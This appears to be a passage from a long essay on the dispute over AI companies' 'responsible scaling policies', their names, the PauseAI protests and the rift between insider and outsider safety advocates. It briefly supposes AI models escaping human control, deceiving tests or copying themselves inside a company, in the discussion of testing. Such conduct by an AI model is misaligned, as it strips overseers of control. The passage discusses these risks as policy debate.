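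Oliver Habryka, who ran the forum LessWrong, complained in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue with the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that the name made the speed of scaling sound like the main test of whether a company was acting responsibly. He also objected to ARC Evals' definition, under which a policy "specifies" what a developer can handle safely, arguing that a company can only state what it believes it can handle. Greenblatt agreed that the definition needed the word "claim" and that the name suggested false things, but he doubted that this did much harm.

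Christiano conceded in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that the name might be wrong. Even if very good policies cut the risk tenfold, private companies might still be causing a 1% risk of extinction, and he thought people could reasonably complain that this was not "responsible". He saw one advantage in the word, since a company that calls itself responsible has to defend the claim. Critics were already attacking that claim, but a minister was more likely to see a policy's name than a forum comment criticizing it.

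### The proposed names

| Proposed name | Who proposed it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Safety Commitments | Simeon Campos | Doesn't announce the result of a safety test before anyone has run it, and makes clear that the policy is neither sufficient nor a model for law |
| Responsible training and deployment policy | Joe Collman | Companies can train and deploy models responsibly, but may not be able to scale responsibly |
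| AGI Scaling Policy | James Payor | More honest, because it drops the suggestion that the scaling is responsible |
| Conditional Pause Commitments | Oliver Habryka | Asks companies when they would stop and when they would resume, so that others can criticise the answers |

The name Habryka suggested best fits Hubinger's description of the policies as pauses. It would also have embarrassed a company that had no firm written condition for pausing. Greenblatt preferred it to the original name but pointed out that it left out the protections, which determine whether a company has to pause at all.

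Campos had spent about ten months helping to write AI standards for European and international bodies, and he wanted more than a new name. He proposed that every policy open with a statement that the company had adopted it alone, in the middle of a race, and could not show that it was enough to manage catastrophic risks. The company would also say that governments should not turn the policy into law, and would point to a second document with the measures it did consider sufficient, which regulators should impose.

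Anthropic partly agreed with its critics. At Bletchley Park, Amodei told ministers that scaling policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it", and that his company's first attempt was almost certainly imperfect. Campos thought legislators should start from ordinary risk management instead of scaling policies. Under that approach, a company first decides how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its risk is below that level.

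Collman suggested that each company publish separate policies for what it would do alone and what it would do under an agreement with other companies or countries. If the two were identical, he wrote, the company had "screwed up". Hubinger, who said he was no lawyer, thought competition law currently made this impossible. Competition law would be a problem for an actual agreement between rivals, but probably less of one for a company that only published what it would accept. Anthropic's 2026 revision has roughly the structure Collman described, though the company created it partly by turning old promises into recommendations.

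Campos, Collman and Habryka did not speak for any pause group. Akash Wasil, who wrote the most detailed comment under Hubinger's essay, had ties to one, Control AI, for which he had written *Taking control* with Miotti.

### The ideal policy and the published one

Wasil called Hubinger's essay the clearest case for scaling policies so far, but accused supporters of a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of winning people over with a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when someone objects. He feared that politicians would take praise for what a scaling policy could be as praise for what Anthropic had published.

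To show the difference, he made up part of a good policy, under which a company would stop scaling if a model scored above 20 on a "Hubinger Deception Screener" and wait until the model scored below 10 on a second, more conservative test. He also listed five things that a good policy would contain, and Anthropic's first policy had some of them.

| What Wasil wanted | What Anthropic's policy contained |
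|---|---|
| Specific tests for specific dangerous abilities | Sample tasks for acting without human help; tests for biological weapons still in preparation |
| Fixed consequences when a test gives a warning | A pause if protections were missing, unless staff decided that the test had been too strict |
| Named safeguards, with reasons to expect them to work | Security measures and expert testing for ASL-3; only guesses for ASL-4 |
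| Evidence that the tests would exist in time, work and err towards caution | A safety margin, and an admission that such tests were "fundamentally difficult" |
| A way to deal with less careful competitors | None, apart from an exception for extreme emergencies |

Wasil wrote as though Anthropic had named no tests at all, which was unfair because it had named autonomy tasks and a pass mark for them. He was right that it had not named tests for biological weapons or for ASL-4. The lack of ASL-4 tests mattered more to people who feared that AI would escape human control, because Anthropic expected to face that danger at that level.

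Other critics made the same complaint. Habryka thought people were confusing Anthropic's document with a "platonic ideal" that ARC Evals had in mind. Campos argued that a framework that allowed ambitious promises gave cover to companies that made weak ones. Christiano's estimate of a tenfold reduction in risk shows how the confusion could arise. He told a sceptical reader that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development", which no company's policy could provide. After some persuasion, the reader estimated that such policies would divide the risk by about 1.25. Wasil worried that officials who heard the tenfold figure would conclude they already had a good enough plan.

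Zach Stein-Perlman, another reader of Hubinger's essay, replied that Anthropic and ARC Evals had not been reckless in leaving out the specific tests. He called writing such a policy "a hard open problem" and doubted that he, Wasil or anyone else could do much better. He invited Wasil to suggest better commitments. Wasil thought he could produce some in a week or two with a few advisers, but that the commitments would probably be more burdensome for Anthropic and the company might refuse them.

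But Wasil's main answer was that the difficulty of writing a good enough policy was a reason to ask governments to act. If nobody could write one, he argued, supporters should tell governments so and add that the world might need to pause for decades. Governments could meanwhile start to monitor chips, set up international institutions and give themselves emergency powers. Stein-Perlman's point about tests applies to regulators too, since a government can't require a test that nobody has invented. It applies much less to Wasil's proposals, because officials can count chips or gain the power to shut down a data centre without knowing how to detect deception in a model.

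Hubinger had another reason for leaving the later requirements blank. He wanted companies eventually to prove that they understood their models well enough to notice anything their other tests had missed. Nobody could yet measure that understanding in a way that a company couldn't easily game, so he expected any requirement written in 2023 to be bad. Collman replied that waiting would let companies choose whatever standard they could meet by then. He wanted extremely cautious default limits from the start, which a company could relax only after outside reviewers had accepted its argument.

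Collman also doubted that Wasil's ideal policy would be safe. He expected its tests to miss something eventually, because tests cover only the problems that someone has thought of. When he raised this with Christiano, Christiano agreed that unknown problems were a valid concern but answered that critics could not move the burden of proof "by fiat". In Christiano's view, no company would have a reason to stop until critics convinced developers and governments that such problems could cause a catastrophe. Collman suggested keeping some known problems secret to test whether safety methods solved problems their designers did not know about.

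Greenblatt, who had argued the optimistic side against Habryka, later doubted that companies would ever commit to specific tests that they could not cheat. In a comment added to *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, he preferred that companies promise to let an outside body examine all the relevant evidence and publicly state how large the risk was. He also wished he had said that companies would probably not pause on their own, and that the policies could therefore help mainly by building agreement or encouraging work on protections.

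Supporters often described Anthropic's policy as a first version that would become more ambitious. Campos asked for an example of this happening within five years in any industry. He could think only of aviation, which had taken decades and many crashes. Karnofsky replied that individual companies often revise their policies faster than whole industries revise their standards. Anthropic did move quickly, replacing its policy after thirteen months. But the 2024 version let the company consider lowering its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold, a justification the first version had ruled out. Karnofsky later said on a podcast that scaling policies had never been meant as a promise to pause regardless of what others did, though the 2023 policy gave readers little sign of this.

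### Critics who wanted no such policies

Some critics would have rejected the policies under any name because they thought scaling itself was reckless. Soares had made a similar point in MIRI's review, though he still welcomed the policies as a first step. One forum writer told Hubinger that nobody could scale responsibly while subjecting the world to a 10–25% risk of extinction. This overstated Amodei's estimate, as Control AI had done. The writer wanted the leading companies to set an example by stopping at once, and to resume scaling only if experts around the world agreed that it was safe or people approved it in a global vote.

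Hubinger answered that he was quite confident of at least two more tenfold increases in scale "before the world ends". He wanted governments to turn good scaling policies into law during that time, and did not trust the world's median voter to judge whether a model was safe. The writer pointed out that two tenfold increases might take only a couple of years, leaving very little time for companies to write good policies, governments to copy them and regulators to begin enforcing them. Another reader, who returned to Hubinger's essay after Karnofsky's podcast, observed that voluntary policies had arrived but binding ones mostly had not, except perhaps in the European Union's code of practice.

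The writer also thought the policies looked very close to safety-washing, a charge that Leahy and Alfour had made in their essay. Another critic set out the reasoning more fully:

- Anthropic's policy covered only disasters that a model caused directly, and let the company continue until its own staff considered that risk too high.
- The company had invented a new kind of risk management and ignored established methods.
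- If governments adopted it, they would give people a feeling of safety and pay less attention to the harm AI was already doing.

The same critic rejected Christiano's worry that chips would pile up during a pause. Companies build chip factories because they expect to train larger models, the critic argued, so a pause that investors believed in would also reduce the supply of chips. This is a fair point about a long pause, but it is weaker for a short one, since factories would probably keep running if their owners expected training to resume within months.

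If safety-washing means a deliberate attempt to mislead, the evidence for it is weak. Amodei said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. A company that wanted only a reassuring document could have produced one with much less effort, as several of Anthropic's competitors did for the Bletchley summit. Wasil had heard claims that the policies were meant to dilute the debate, but he wasn't convinced.

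The effect is harder to dismiss. Wasil expected the British government to want something it could show voters, and after the summit a minister counted the companies' publications among its achievements. But we can't know from this whether ministers would otherwise have passed a law. Companies can also comply with a law on paper without serving its purpose, so regulation would not rule out safety-washing either.

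Whether the reassurance was false depends on how dangerous the permitted models were, and estimates varied widely. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew about the yearly chance that an ASL-3 model would cause human extinction, and they put it at several per cent, up to 5%. He suggested that "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name if the risk was even 1%. Greenblatt put the overall risk below 1% for as long as Anthropic's tests showed that a model was still at ASL-2. The estimates are not directly comparable, because Campos's figures were for a more dangerous class of model. His informal sample may well also have leaned towards people who shared his worries.

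To settle the matter, Campos proposed that an independent body choose forecasters, AI experts and risk-management specialists to publicly estimate the chance that someone would steal an ASL-3 model, use it to make a bioweapon or cause some other disaster with it. Anthropic had called some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. Nuclear regulators had faced similar uncertainty in the 1970s, when hardly any plants had failed, and had learned to make numerical estimates anyway. Campos admitted, however, that specialists in other industries considered the existing international standards for AI risk weak, so starting from them would not have been enough.

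### What the companies called their policies

OpenAI avoided Anthropic's term "responsible scaling policy" from the start. In its October 2023 response to the British government, it announced a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", explaining that AI could make "dramatic increases in capability without significant increase in scale", for instance through better algorithms. Its concern was technical. It worried that a policy about scaling would cover too little, whereas Collman and Campos worried that the name promised too much. One forum reader thought "risk-informed" sounded more honest than "responsible", but "development policy" still suggests that development will continue.

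By December OpenAI had renamed the document the Preparedness Framework. The name probably came from the Preparedness team, which OpenAI had said in October it was setting up to run the policy. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a December forum post, described the document as a scaling policy, though OpenAI didn't call it one. The post praised its structure, but a day later its writer added that a model might be able to kill everyone without reaching the highest danger level in any category. OpenAI kept the name for the 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework*, which describes its purpose as tracking and preparing for abilities that create new risks of severe harm.

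Google DeepMind called its policy the "Frontier Safety Framework", according to a comparison by Longterm Wiki, a reference site. The British government already used "frontier AI" for the most advanced models, and the term reappeared in the title of the Seoul summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* said companies had agreed to "RSPs" in Seoul, so people who followed the subject still used the old name even where officials had dropped it.

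Campos's "Voluntary Safety Commitments" probably did not inspire the similar Seoul title, since the White House had announced "voluntary commitments" from AI companies in July 2023, three months before his proposal. A reader of *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* revived Campos's phrase as a name for the whole class of documents, arguing that "RSP" was a bad name and confusing because Anthropic's own policy was called that.

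Another participant objected that "voluntary safety commitments" was too broad. A company might, for example, promise excellent security by 2026 without saying what it would do if a model became dangerous sooner. This person reserved "RSP" for policies with limits on training, red lines set in advance, public scrutiny before a company crossed them, and some outside check that it had kept its word. The first reader replied that no published policy met this standard, but agreed that a specific name was useful, if only to distinguish these policies from better ones that might follow.

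No public evidence links any of the companies' choices of name to the critics. OpenAI gave a different reason for its choice, and rivals had an obvious motive not to name their policies after a competitor's. The strongest case for the critics' influence is the British government, which promoted "responsible capability scaling" in 2023 and, after Control AI had campaigned against it, endorsed a document without the phrase in 2024. But South Korea was a joint host and many companies had to agree on the wording, so the phrase could easily have been omitted without the campaign.

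Anthropic kept the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" through its 2024 and 2026 revisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies. Karnofsky eventually leaned towards agreeing with the critics that another name would be better, but doubted that it still mattered, since the companies were already using different names.

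## PauseAI and the protests at AI company offices

Critics argued over the name "responsible scaling" mostly on forums that few outsiders read, while PauseAI wanted to reach people beyond those forums. Its leaders, Meindertsma and Elmore, usually attacked the ideas behind scaling policies without naming the policies. They objected to letting a company build a more capable model before anyone knows whether it is safe, and to letting the company write its own rules.

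### When development could resume

PauseAI's October 2024 proposal calls for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would have to approve training runs above a certain size, and the proposal suggests a threshold of one billion parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion, so the agency would have to check many models that nobody considers dangerous. It could allow training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed". Narrow systems, such as those that detect cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

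| Question | Anthropic's 2023 policy | PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When does training stop? | When a test gives a warning and the next level's protections are missing | At once, for general systems above GPT-4's level |
| What must happen before it resumes? | The company puts the protections in place, or decides that the test was too strict | Developers can guarantee safety, and the technology is under democratic control |
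| Who decides? | The company | An international agency |
| What if nobody can meet the condition? | Training stays paused unless the board amends the policy | The ban becomes permanent |

A company can often meet a scaling policy's conditions by protecting a model it doesn't understand, for instance with better security against theft. PauseAI wanted assurance about the model itself. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview recorded shortly before a protest in February 2024, Elmore said she might stop campaigning after a breakthrough such as researchers being able to tell from a model's weights, without running it, what it would do. She would not say how much money or how many researchers would be enough, because their work might only confirm that the problem had no solution.

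Hubinger and Elmore wanted much the same kind of understanding, but Elmore wanted it before anyone trained the next model, while Hubinger wanted it only once models might be capable of taking over. Elmore preferred the word "pause", though she had asked Scott Alexander to list her under "stop" in his survey of the autumn debate.

Elmore would have accepted some compromises. One was licensing all AI hardware, with rules that let governments cut off its use if development became dangerous. Another was a limit on AI capabilities. A model that could run a town without human help, for example, would count as unsafe. This limit resembles a capability threshold in a scaling policy, except that a government would enforce it. Elmore rarely discussed such compromises in public because listeners came away thinking they were what she wanted.

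PauseAI also wanted individual countries to act without waiting for a treaty, starting with the United States or even just California, though it accepted that no country or company would hold back for long if its rivals did not. Elmore thought the United States should pause whatever China did, since the country in the lead would have to slow down first to win the others' confidence. Christiano feared that a pause covering only some countries would move the work to places with laxer rules. Elmore's argument gives a reason to think that a pause might spread, but it does not remove that risk.

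PauseAI expected training to become so cheap that somebody might one day build a superintelligence on home computers. In the most intrusive part of its proposal, it therefore suggested considering limits on better chips and on the publication of more efficient training methods, which governments could suppress as they do illegal pornography. Unlike a scaling policy, which binds only the company that agreed to it, these measures would bind academics and hobbyists who had not agreed to them, and governments would find it hard to enforce them without reading a lot of people's work.

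### Elmore's objection to testing

Elmore said it was "very convenient" that people had come to believe the way to make AI safe was to "develop and then do evals". Developers still had to build a model, without knowing it was safe, before anyone could test it. She compared waiting for the right moment to pause with planning to brake just before a cliff. She argued that a developer who knew where the cliff was would already have solved much of the problem.

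Anthropic built a safety margin into its tests for this reason. The margin allows for some error in estimating where danger begins, but it helps little if the company has no good estimate. PauseAI took a milder position than Elmore. Its proposal includes tests for dangerous abilities and says only that relying on them fully "is not enough".

Hubinger had claimed that careful engineering could make tests of a model's abilities reliable. One critic replied that people keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model, such as having it reason step by step, and that a model connected to other software can do things the model alone cannot. Hubinger agreed that he had probably overstated the claim. But he thought such gains were small compared with those from scaling, and that a company could keep its strongest models mostly in-house, where it could test each use. Since 2024, developers have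 made large gains by training models to reason at length before they answer, which weakens his argument that such gains are comparatively small.

PauseAI later objected to the second point as well. Its *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance* argues that a model could copy itself or build a stronger successor inside the company, before any customer had access to it. But the same page proposes a global "Pause Button" for governments to press when tests show that developers are entering "the danger zone". PauseAI wants countries to agree on the same tests and red lines as a step towards a treaty. This is a conditional pause much like the one Hubinger had recommended, except that it would be compulsory and cover every developer. Elmore's objection about the cliff also applies to it.

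Some people who accepted the idea of a pause thought 2023 or 2024 was too early for one. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, argued that a pause would achieve more later, when AI was speeding up its own development, and that a voluntary pause before then might use up the chance. Elmore replied that a pause would become more popular as people got used to the idea, and that campaigners had to start asking now to win one at any date. Both could be right, because Shulman was discussing when to pause and Elmore mainly when to campaign. But Elmore also wanted the pause itself to start early, because if governments stopped development well before AI became dangerous, someone who broke the rules with hoarded chips would still be some way from building dangerous AI.

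She gave the same answer to people who expected the public to rise up after a "warning shot", an accident that would frighten everyone but not end everything. In her view, social movements that look spontaneous usually have organisers already in place. She also thought there might be no warning shot, because the next accident could be the one that ends everything.

### The protests of 2023 and early 2024

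PauseAI lists fifteen protests between May 2023 and February 2024 and marks two of them as not officially its own. Eleven took place before Anthropic published the first scaling policy, so they could not have been a response to one. The list does not include attendance.

| Date | Place | Reported turnout | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–23 May 2023 | Google DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco, Microsoft in Brussels | – | AI development in general |
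| 29 September 2023 | Meta, San Francisco | 25, by Elmore's count | Meta's publication of model weights |
| 21 October 2023 | About seven cities on three continents | – | Governments, ahead of the Bletchley summit |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | – | The summit itself |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Dozens | OpenAI's military work, its changed rules and AGI |
| 13 May 2024 | Thirteen countries | About 20 in London | Governments, ahead of the Seoul summit |

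None of the demands reported for these protests mentioned scaling policies. The Meta protest, which *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) advertised under Elmore's name, took place ten days after Anthropic's policy came into force. It was about Meta giving away its models' weights. Anthropic's policy also ruled this out for dangerous models, because it committed the company to preventing thieves from copying their weights, so a supporter of scaling policies could have joined the protest without contradiction.

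The demands of 21 October came closest to an argument against the policies. PauseAI (2023) asked ministers to regulate models before training started, because a new ability is very hard to contain once a model has it. It wanted companies to publicly support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from pausing alone. It also quoted Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, who had called a pause "premature" and did not expect "hard controls". Meindertsma welcomed Britain's leadership on AI safety but thought it showed too little urgency.

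The organisers' press release announced protests in eight countries that day, but *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, an announcement made the day before the protests, listed seven locations in six countries. Elmore later spoke of seven protests, so the smaller number is probably right.

Her part of it was in a San Francisco park, where the protesters wore orange shirts. It got less press coverage than she had expected, and less than the Meta protest. She suspected that reporters had found the earlier protest easier to explain because people had stood outside a company's building and wanted that company to stop. Many reporters also already had complaints about Meta and wanted her opinion on them. She concluded that the next protest should be at a company's office, and she chose OpenAI's.

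On 13 May 2024 PauseAI again directed its protests at governments. In London, protesters gathered outside the science and technology ministry and chanted "stop the race, it's not safe", as Gordon (2024) reported in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) reported protests in 14 cities and said the aim was to influence the ministers who would attend the Seoul summit a week later. The summit led to voluntary promises from companies but no treaty.

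The London protesters came for varied reasons. An Oxford student said companies could not be trusted, given how they treated workers and took other people's work to train their models. A freelance writer had lost commissions since ChatGPT's release but was more afraid of what later models might do. Gordon understood the protesters to want development to continue only if companies first let outsiders test their models thoroughly. That is a weaker demand than the one in PauseAI's proposal, and many supporters of scaling policies would have agreed to it.

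### OpenAI's changed rule on military use

In January 2024 OpenAI deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy. Days later the press reported that it was working with the Pentagon. On the evening of 12 February, dozens of people from PauseAI and a smaller group called No AGI met employees leaving the company's San Francisco headquarters and asked them to stop working on advanced AI, VentureBeat reported. The protesters demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. In announcing the protest, the organizers argued more broadly that nobody could trust a company that changed its ethical and safety limits whenever they became inconvenient.

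Elmore questioned OpenAI's promises in general. Altman had said in June 2023 that the company's board could fire him, but when it did so in November, he was back within days. The company had since changed its usage policy as well. Elmore asked "what is the point of these policies" if they did not stop OpenAI from doing anything it wanted. She said that self-governance was not enough and that companies needed outside regulation.

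The military contract was only part of the reason for the protest. Elmore had told The Inside View beforehand that it would be the "news peg" for reporters, and that PauseAI was really protesting against OpenAI because it led the field. She did not know what the company was doing for the Pentagon, and in the interview she mistakenly said that it had amended its charter, a separate statement of its mission. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* described the work as cybersecurity projects. When the interviewer questioned whether it was wise to protest with so little information, Elmore answered that companies deliberately kept outsiders from knowing more. Another participant made a better case for the protest, arguing that if nobody objected to a small change in the rules, OpenAI would find the next one easier.

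Her argument also applies to scaling policies, although she did not say so. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework only two months earlier, and it could rewrite that too. Anthropic's policy had some protection against quiet changes because the board had to approve them. But the board is part of the company, so this protects outsiders only if the directors are willing to resist commercial pressure. The events at OpenAI in November 2023 gave little reason to expect that.

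Anthropic's later revisions support her more strongly than the example she used. In May 2025 Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protections. In February 2026 it made much of that commitment depend on what other developers did. Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises. The first version's warning, however, covered only extreme emergencies. Karnofsky acknowledged that readers could easily have got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

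Such policies may still have an effect. A company that weakens a published promise has to explain itself, and Anthropic's critics could use the old text to criticize the new one. Governments also rewrite laws, but as Elmore pointed out, a company cannot itself change a law that restrains it. It can change its own voluntary policy, however carefully that policy is drafted.

OpenAI kept its Pentagon work and won a larger defence contract in 2025.

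### PauseAI's rules and the break with Stop AI

Sam Kirchner, who ran No AGI, organised the February protest with Elmore, though their aims already differed. Kirchner told VentureBeat that nobody should build AGI at all, because people would lose much of the meaning in their lives if machines did everything for them. Kirchner preferred research on whole-brain emulation. PauseAI would accept AGI if developers could make it safely.

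They could still protest together, but they disagreed about breaking the law. Elmore's rule for PauseAI was "no disruptions", and she wanted its conduct to be "unimpeachable". She did not think disruption was always wrong, but PauseAI was among the first groups in the field, and she wanted the public to know at least one that kept to its basic message and could be trusted. When Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to organise illegal direct action, PauseAI's leaders refused, and the two founded Stop AI. Police later arrested several Stop AI members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

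PauseAI's everyday advice was milder. Its guide for organisers recommends posters, stickers and chalk stencils, and a press release a day or two before the event. It also suggests announcing protests on forums where safety researchers talk. Elmore wanted people to be able to turn up with a sign, without a long briefing, and go for drinks afterwards.

Elmore did see a use for a more provocative group. She had worked in animal advocacy, where people often told her that they didn't mind vegetarians as long as they weren't from PETA, a group known for publicity stunts. She believed that PETA had still changed those people's views on how humans may treat animals, without their noticing. By this reasoning, Stop AI might have helped PauseAI by making it look moderate. But the public may confuse the two groups, particularly when they have similar names and recently protested on the same pavement.

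### Whether the protests worked

Elmore acknowledged that she did not know whether the October protests had affected the summit, that she had not worked out what interested reporters, and that attendance had plateaued. The clearest result of her first protest, which drew 25 people, was more press coverage than she could easily handle.

She thought PauseAI might have more influence on companies' staff than on their leaders. She said people at OpenAI were well paid, enjoyed their work and had friends who admired them for it, and if protests reduced that admiration, a few might leave or turn down a job. Her interviewer, Michaël Trazzi, doubted this. He pointed out that OpenAI's employees had rallied behind Altman during the struggle over his dismissal as chief executive, while a large audience on Twitter cheered them on. He expected a handful of protesters to annoy them. Neither offered evidence,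 and both effects are plausible.

People who hope that protest can stop a technology often cite the European campaign against genetically modified crops. In the late 1990s, activists pulled up trial plots and supermarkets took modified ingredients off their shelves. From 1998 to 2004, the European Union approved no new modified crops, even though seed companies had a lot of money at stake. Widespread distrust can therefore halt a profitable technology with powerful backers, at least in one region and for a few years.

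The European campaign against genetically modified crops is only one case, and people remember it because it succeeded. It's hard to tell how much the protesters achieved, because the mad cow disease scandal had recently destroyed much of the public's trust in food regulators. Shoppers could buy other food, and supermarkets lost little by giving them what they wanted, whereas AI models have hundreds of millions of users who would miss them. A company can also train a new model without customers noticing. Some of the activists broke the law by destroying crops, which PauseAI would not do. Critics of the campaign add that Europe kept out crops most scientists considered safe, which suggests that a movement can win a moratorium without being right about the danger.

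AI protesters started with some public support. PauseAI cites American polls in which 64% to 69% of respondents supported a pause. Elmore found that people she met on the street usually understood the basic worry at once, often without any mention of extinction. But a protest in San Francisco, where much of the industry is based, drew only dozens of people. Most supporters of a pause evidently did not care enough to spend an evening protesting. Elmore expected their support to fall as they found AI useful or grew emotionally attached to chatbot companions, and she saw this as another reason to hurry.

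### Promises, hunger strikes and marches in 2025 and 2026

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI protested in London, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments that Google had made at the Seoul summit. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that spring and published a report on the model's safety tests only some weeks later. About 60 people came, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, under the slogan that AI companies are less regulated than sandwich shops. Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments.

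Elmore had asked in 2024 what the point of such promises was. The London protest suggests one use for them, since a written promise gives campaigners something definite to accuse a company of breaking. It is easier to show that a report came out late than that a model is too dangerous to build. The disadvantage is that Google could have met the complaint by publishing its reports on time and kept training stronger models.

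That September, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if the other leading developers did too. Neither company agreed to the strikers' demands.

The next marches were larger and made a similar demand. PauseAI (2026), which organised the London march with Pull the Plug and other groups, counted more than 300 people walking from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta on 28 February 2026. It called the march the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI. About 200 people marched in San Francisco the same year. The London marchers wanted the heads of the leading companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. PauseAI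 had asked companies for the same thing in October 2023, and the demand is close to Collman's suggestion that each developer publish what it would do if its competitors agreed to do the same. A chief executive could agree without stopping any work that day, but would then find it harder to tell ministers that a pause was an extreme idea.

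## How the dispute divided insider and outsider advocates

The campaigners on those marches and the safety researchers inside the companies feared much the same thing, and many of them knew each other. Insider advocates try to make AI safer by working in AI companies or by advising and negotiating with companies and officials. Outsider advocates use public criticism, campaigns and protest. The argument over scaling policies worsened relations between the two groups, but they had disagreed about tactics before Anthropic published its policy.

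### Disagreement before the first policy

In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, published in October 2023, Elmore described how safety researchers had reacted to Yudkowsky's TIME article that March. She was talking with Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, and the forum user jacobjacob. She recalled that people she had trusted to deal with the problem resisted any move towards politics, and that some made fun of their opponents or pulled rank to avoid the arguments. She said she would not have felt qualified to organise protests if she had not seen this.

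When Miles asked what was hindering advocacy, Elmore said people feared for their job prospects because they thought AI companies would dislike the protests. She did not know whether they were right, and suspected that some found the fear convenient. Miles called it "straightforward cowardice".

The conversation took place a few weeks after Anthropic's policy came into force, but nobody in it mentions scaling policies. It is one campaigner's memory of people who disagreed with her, so it may be unfair to them. Still, by her account the hostility dates to spring 2023, about six months before any scaling policy existed.

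Miles also had reservations unrelated to companies. He became convinced that pausing was better than not pausing, but not that advocating a pause would make the world better. Politics seemed so chaotic to him that he could not tell whether a campaign would help or do harm. He compared careful thinking about AI to work in a chip factory's dust-free rooms, and politics to mud wrestling, and he doubted that one person could do both. One of Elmore's fellow organisers, by contrast, was unsure that a pause was good but more confident that asking for one was. So people who agreed about the policy could disagree about campaigning for it, and some of the division was a matter of temperament.

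Some people's distrust of Anthropic also stems from events before September 2023. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi quotes Ruben Bloom, who says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. They offered this as a reason to worry less. thezvi had the same impression and says Anthropic did nothing to correct it. Both men were writing in 2026, after the company had built some of the most capable models in the world, and neither cited a written promise from the company.

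### Why people chose different sides

Estimates of the danger explain less of the division between insiders and outsiders than one might expect. Karnofsky and Christiano, who both promoted scaling policies, thought a worldwide pause would be best if the choice were theirs. People outside the companies are also not unusually frightened or calm. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The survey only roughly bears on this division, because most academics aren't campaigners and Alexander was answering people who think the companies' warnings are marketing.

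Two narrower disagreements about danger matter more, one about timing and the other about the value of partial success. On timing, Karnofsky still thought in 2026 that existing models posed little catastrophic risk, and that a global pause in 2023 would have prevented a lot of useful safety research with almost no benefit. On partial success, he tries to reduce risk "on the margin" and rejects the view, close to MIRI's, that humanity must either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face almost certain disaster. He would see considerable value in a policy that cut the risk by a fifth, while MIRI would see almost none.

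The camps differed more clearly in their beliefs about politics. Elmore wept with relief when polls taken after the March letter showed that most people favoured a pause, because it meant safety researchers were not alone. Karnofsky doubted that a campaign would produce the right kind of pause. Three years later, the camps still read the evidence differently. Karnofsky thought the lack of political will to slow AI was an even stronger argument against immediate-pause campaigns than against scaling policies. Habryka, who had criticised the policies in 2023, thought support for slowing AI was about as strong as he had expected, or slightly stronger.

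The most obvious suspicion, and the hardest to test, is that money and employment contributed to the divide. In June 2025 Elmore complained in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a series of posts, of a "serious courage problem" in effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many safety researchers belong. She said people were afraid to oppose AI companies or to lose "legitimacy" by not being associated with them. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* reports that she replied "Sellout" when the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced that November that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. Habryka has estimated that almost half of the field's safety talent works at Anthropic. If he is roughly right, many of the people best qualified to criticise the company depend on it for a salary, or have friends who do.

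People who already think an AI company can do good are more likely to join one, so their opinions may have led to the job rather than the other way around. Leahy ran an AI company and still campaigned for a halt. Comparing what people said before and after they were hired would help. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic, is one person whose statements can be compared this way. Habryka, a harsh critic of Anthropic, found Karnofsky's statements about scaling policies consistent over the years, which counts against the idea that joining the company changed his mind. However, Karnofsky's family had a financial interest in Anthropic before he wrote about the policies.

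Distrust explains why the quarrel became so bitter. People can agree about the danger and about what politicians will accept, and still disagree about whether to rely on a company's promise. The policies could do little to change anyone's temperament or estimate of the risk of extinction, but they gave people a specific promise to rely on, and then a specific reason to feel misled. The quarrel exposed disagreements about danger and politics that already existed, and it deepened the distrust.

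### Whether the camps help or hurt each other

Elmore's example of PETA suggested that a radical group can help moderate ones. Miles similarly wished there were enough campaigners to cover the whole range of opinion, including proud Luddites he could argue with, so that no single group had to speak for everyone. On this view, a demand to stop AI makes testing and licensing look reasonable.

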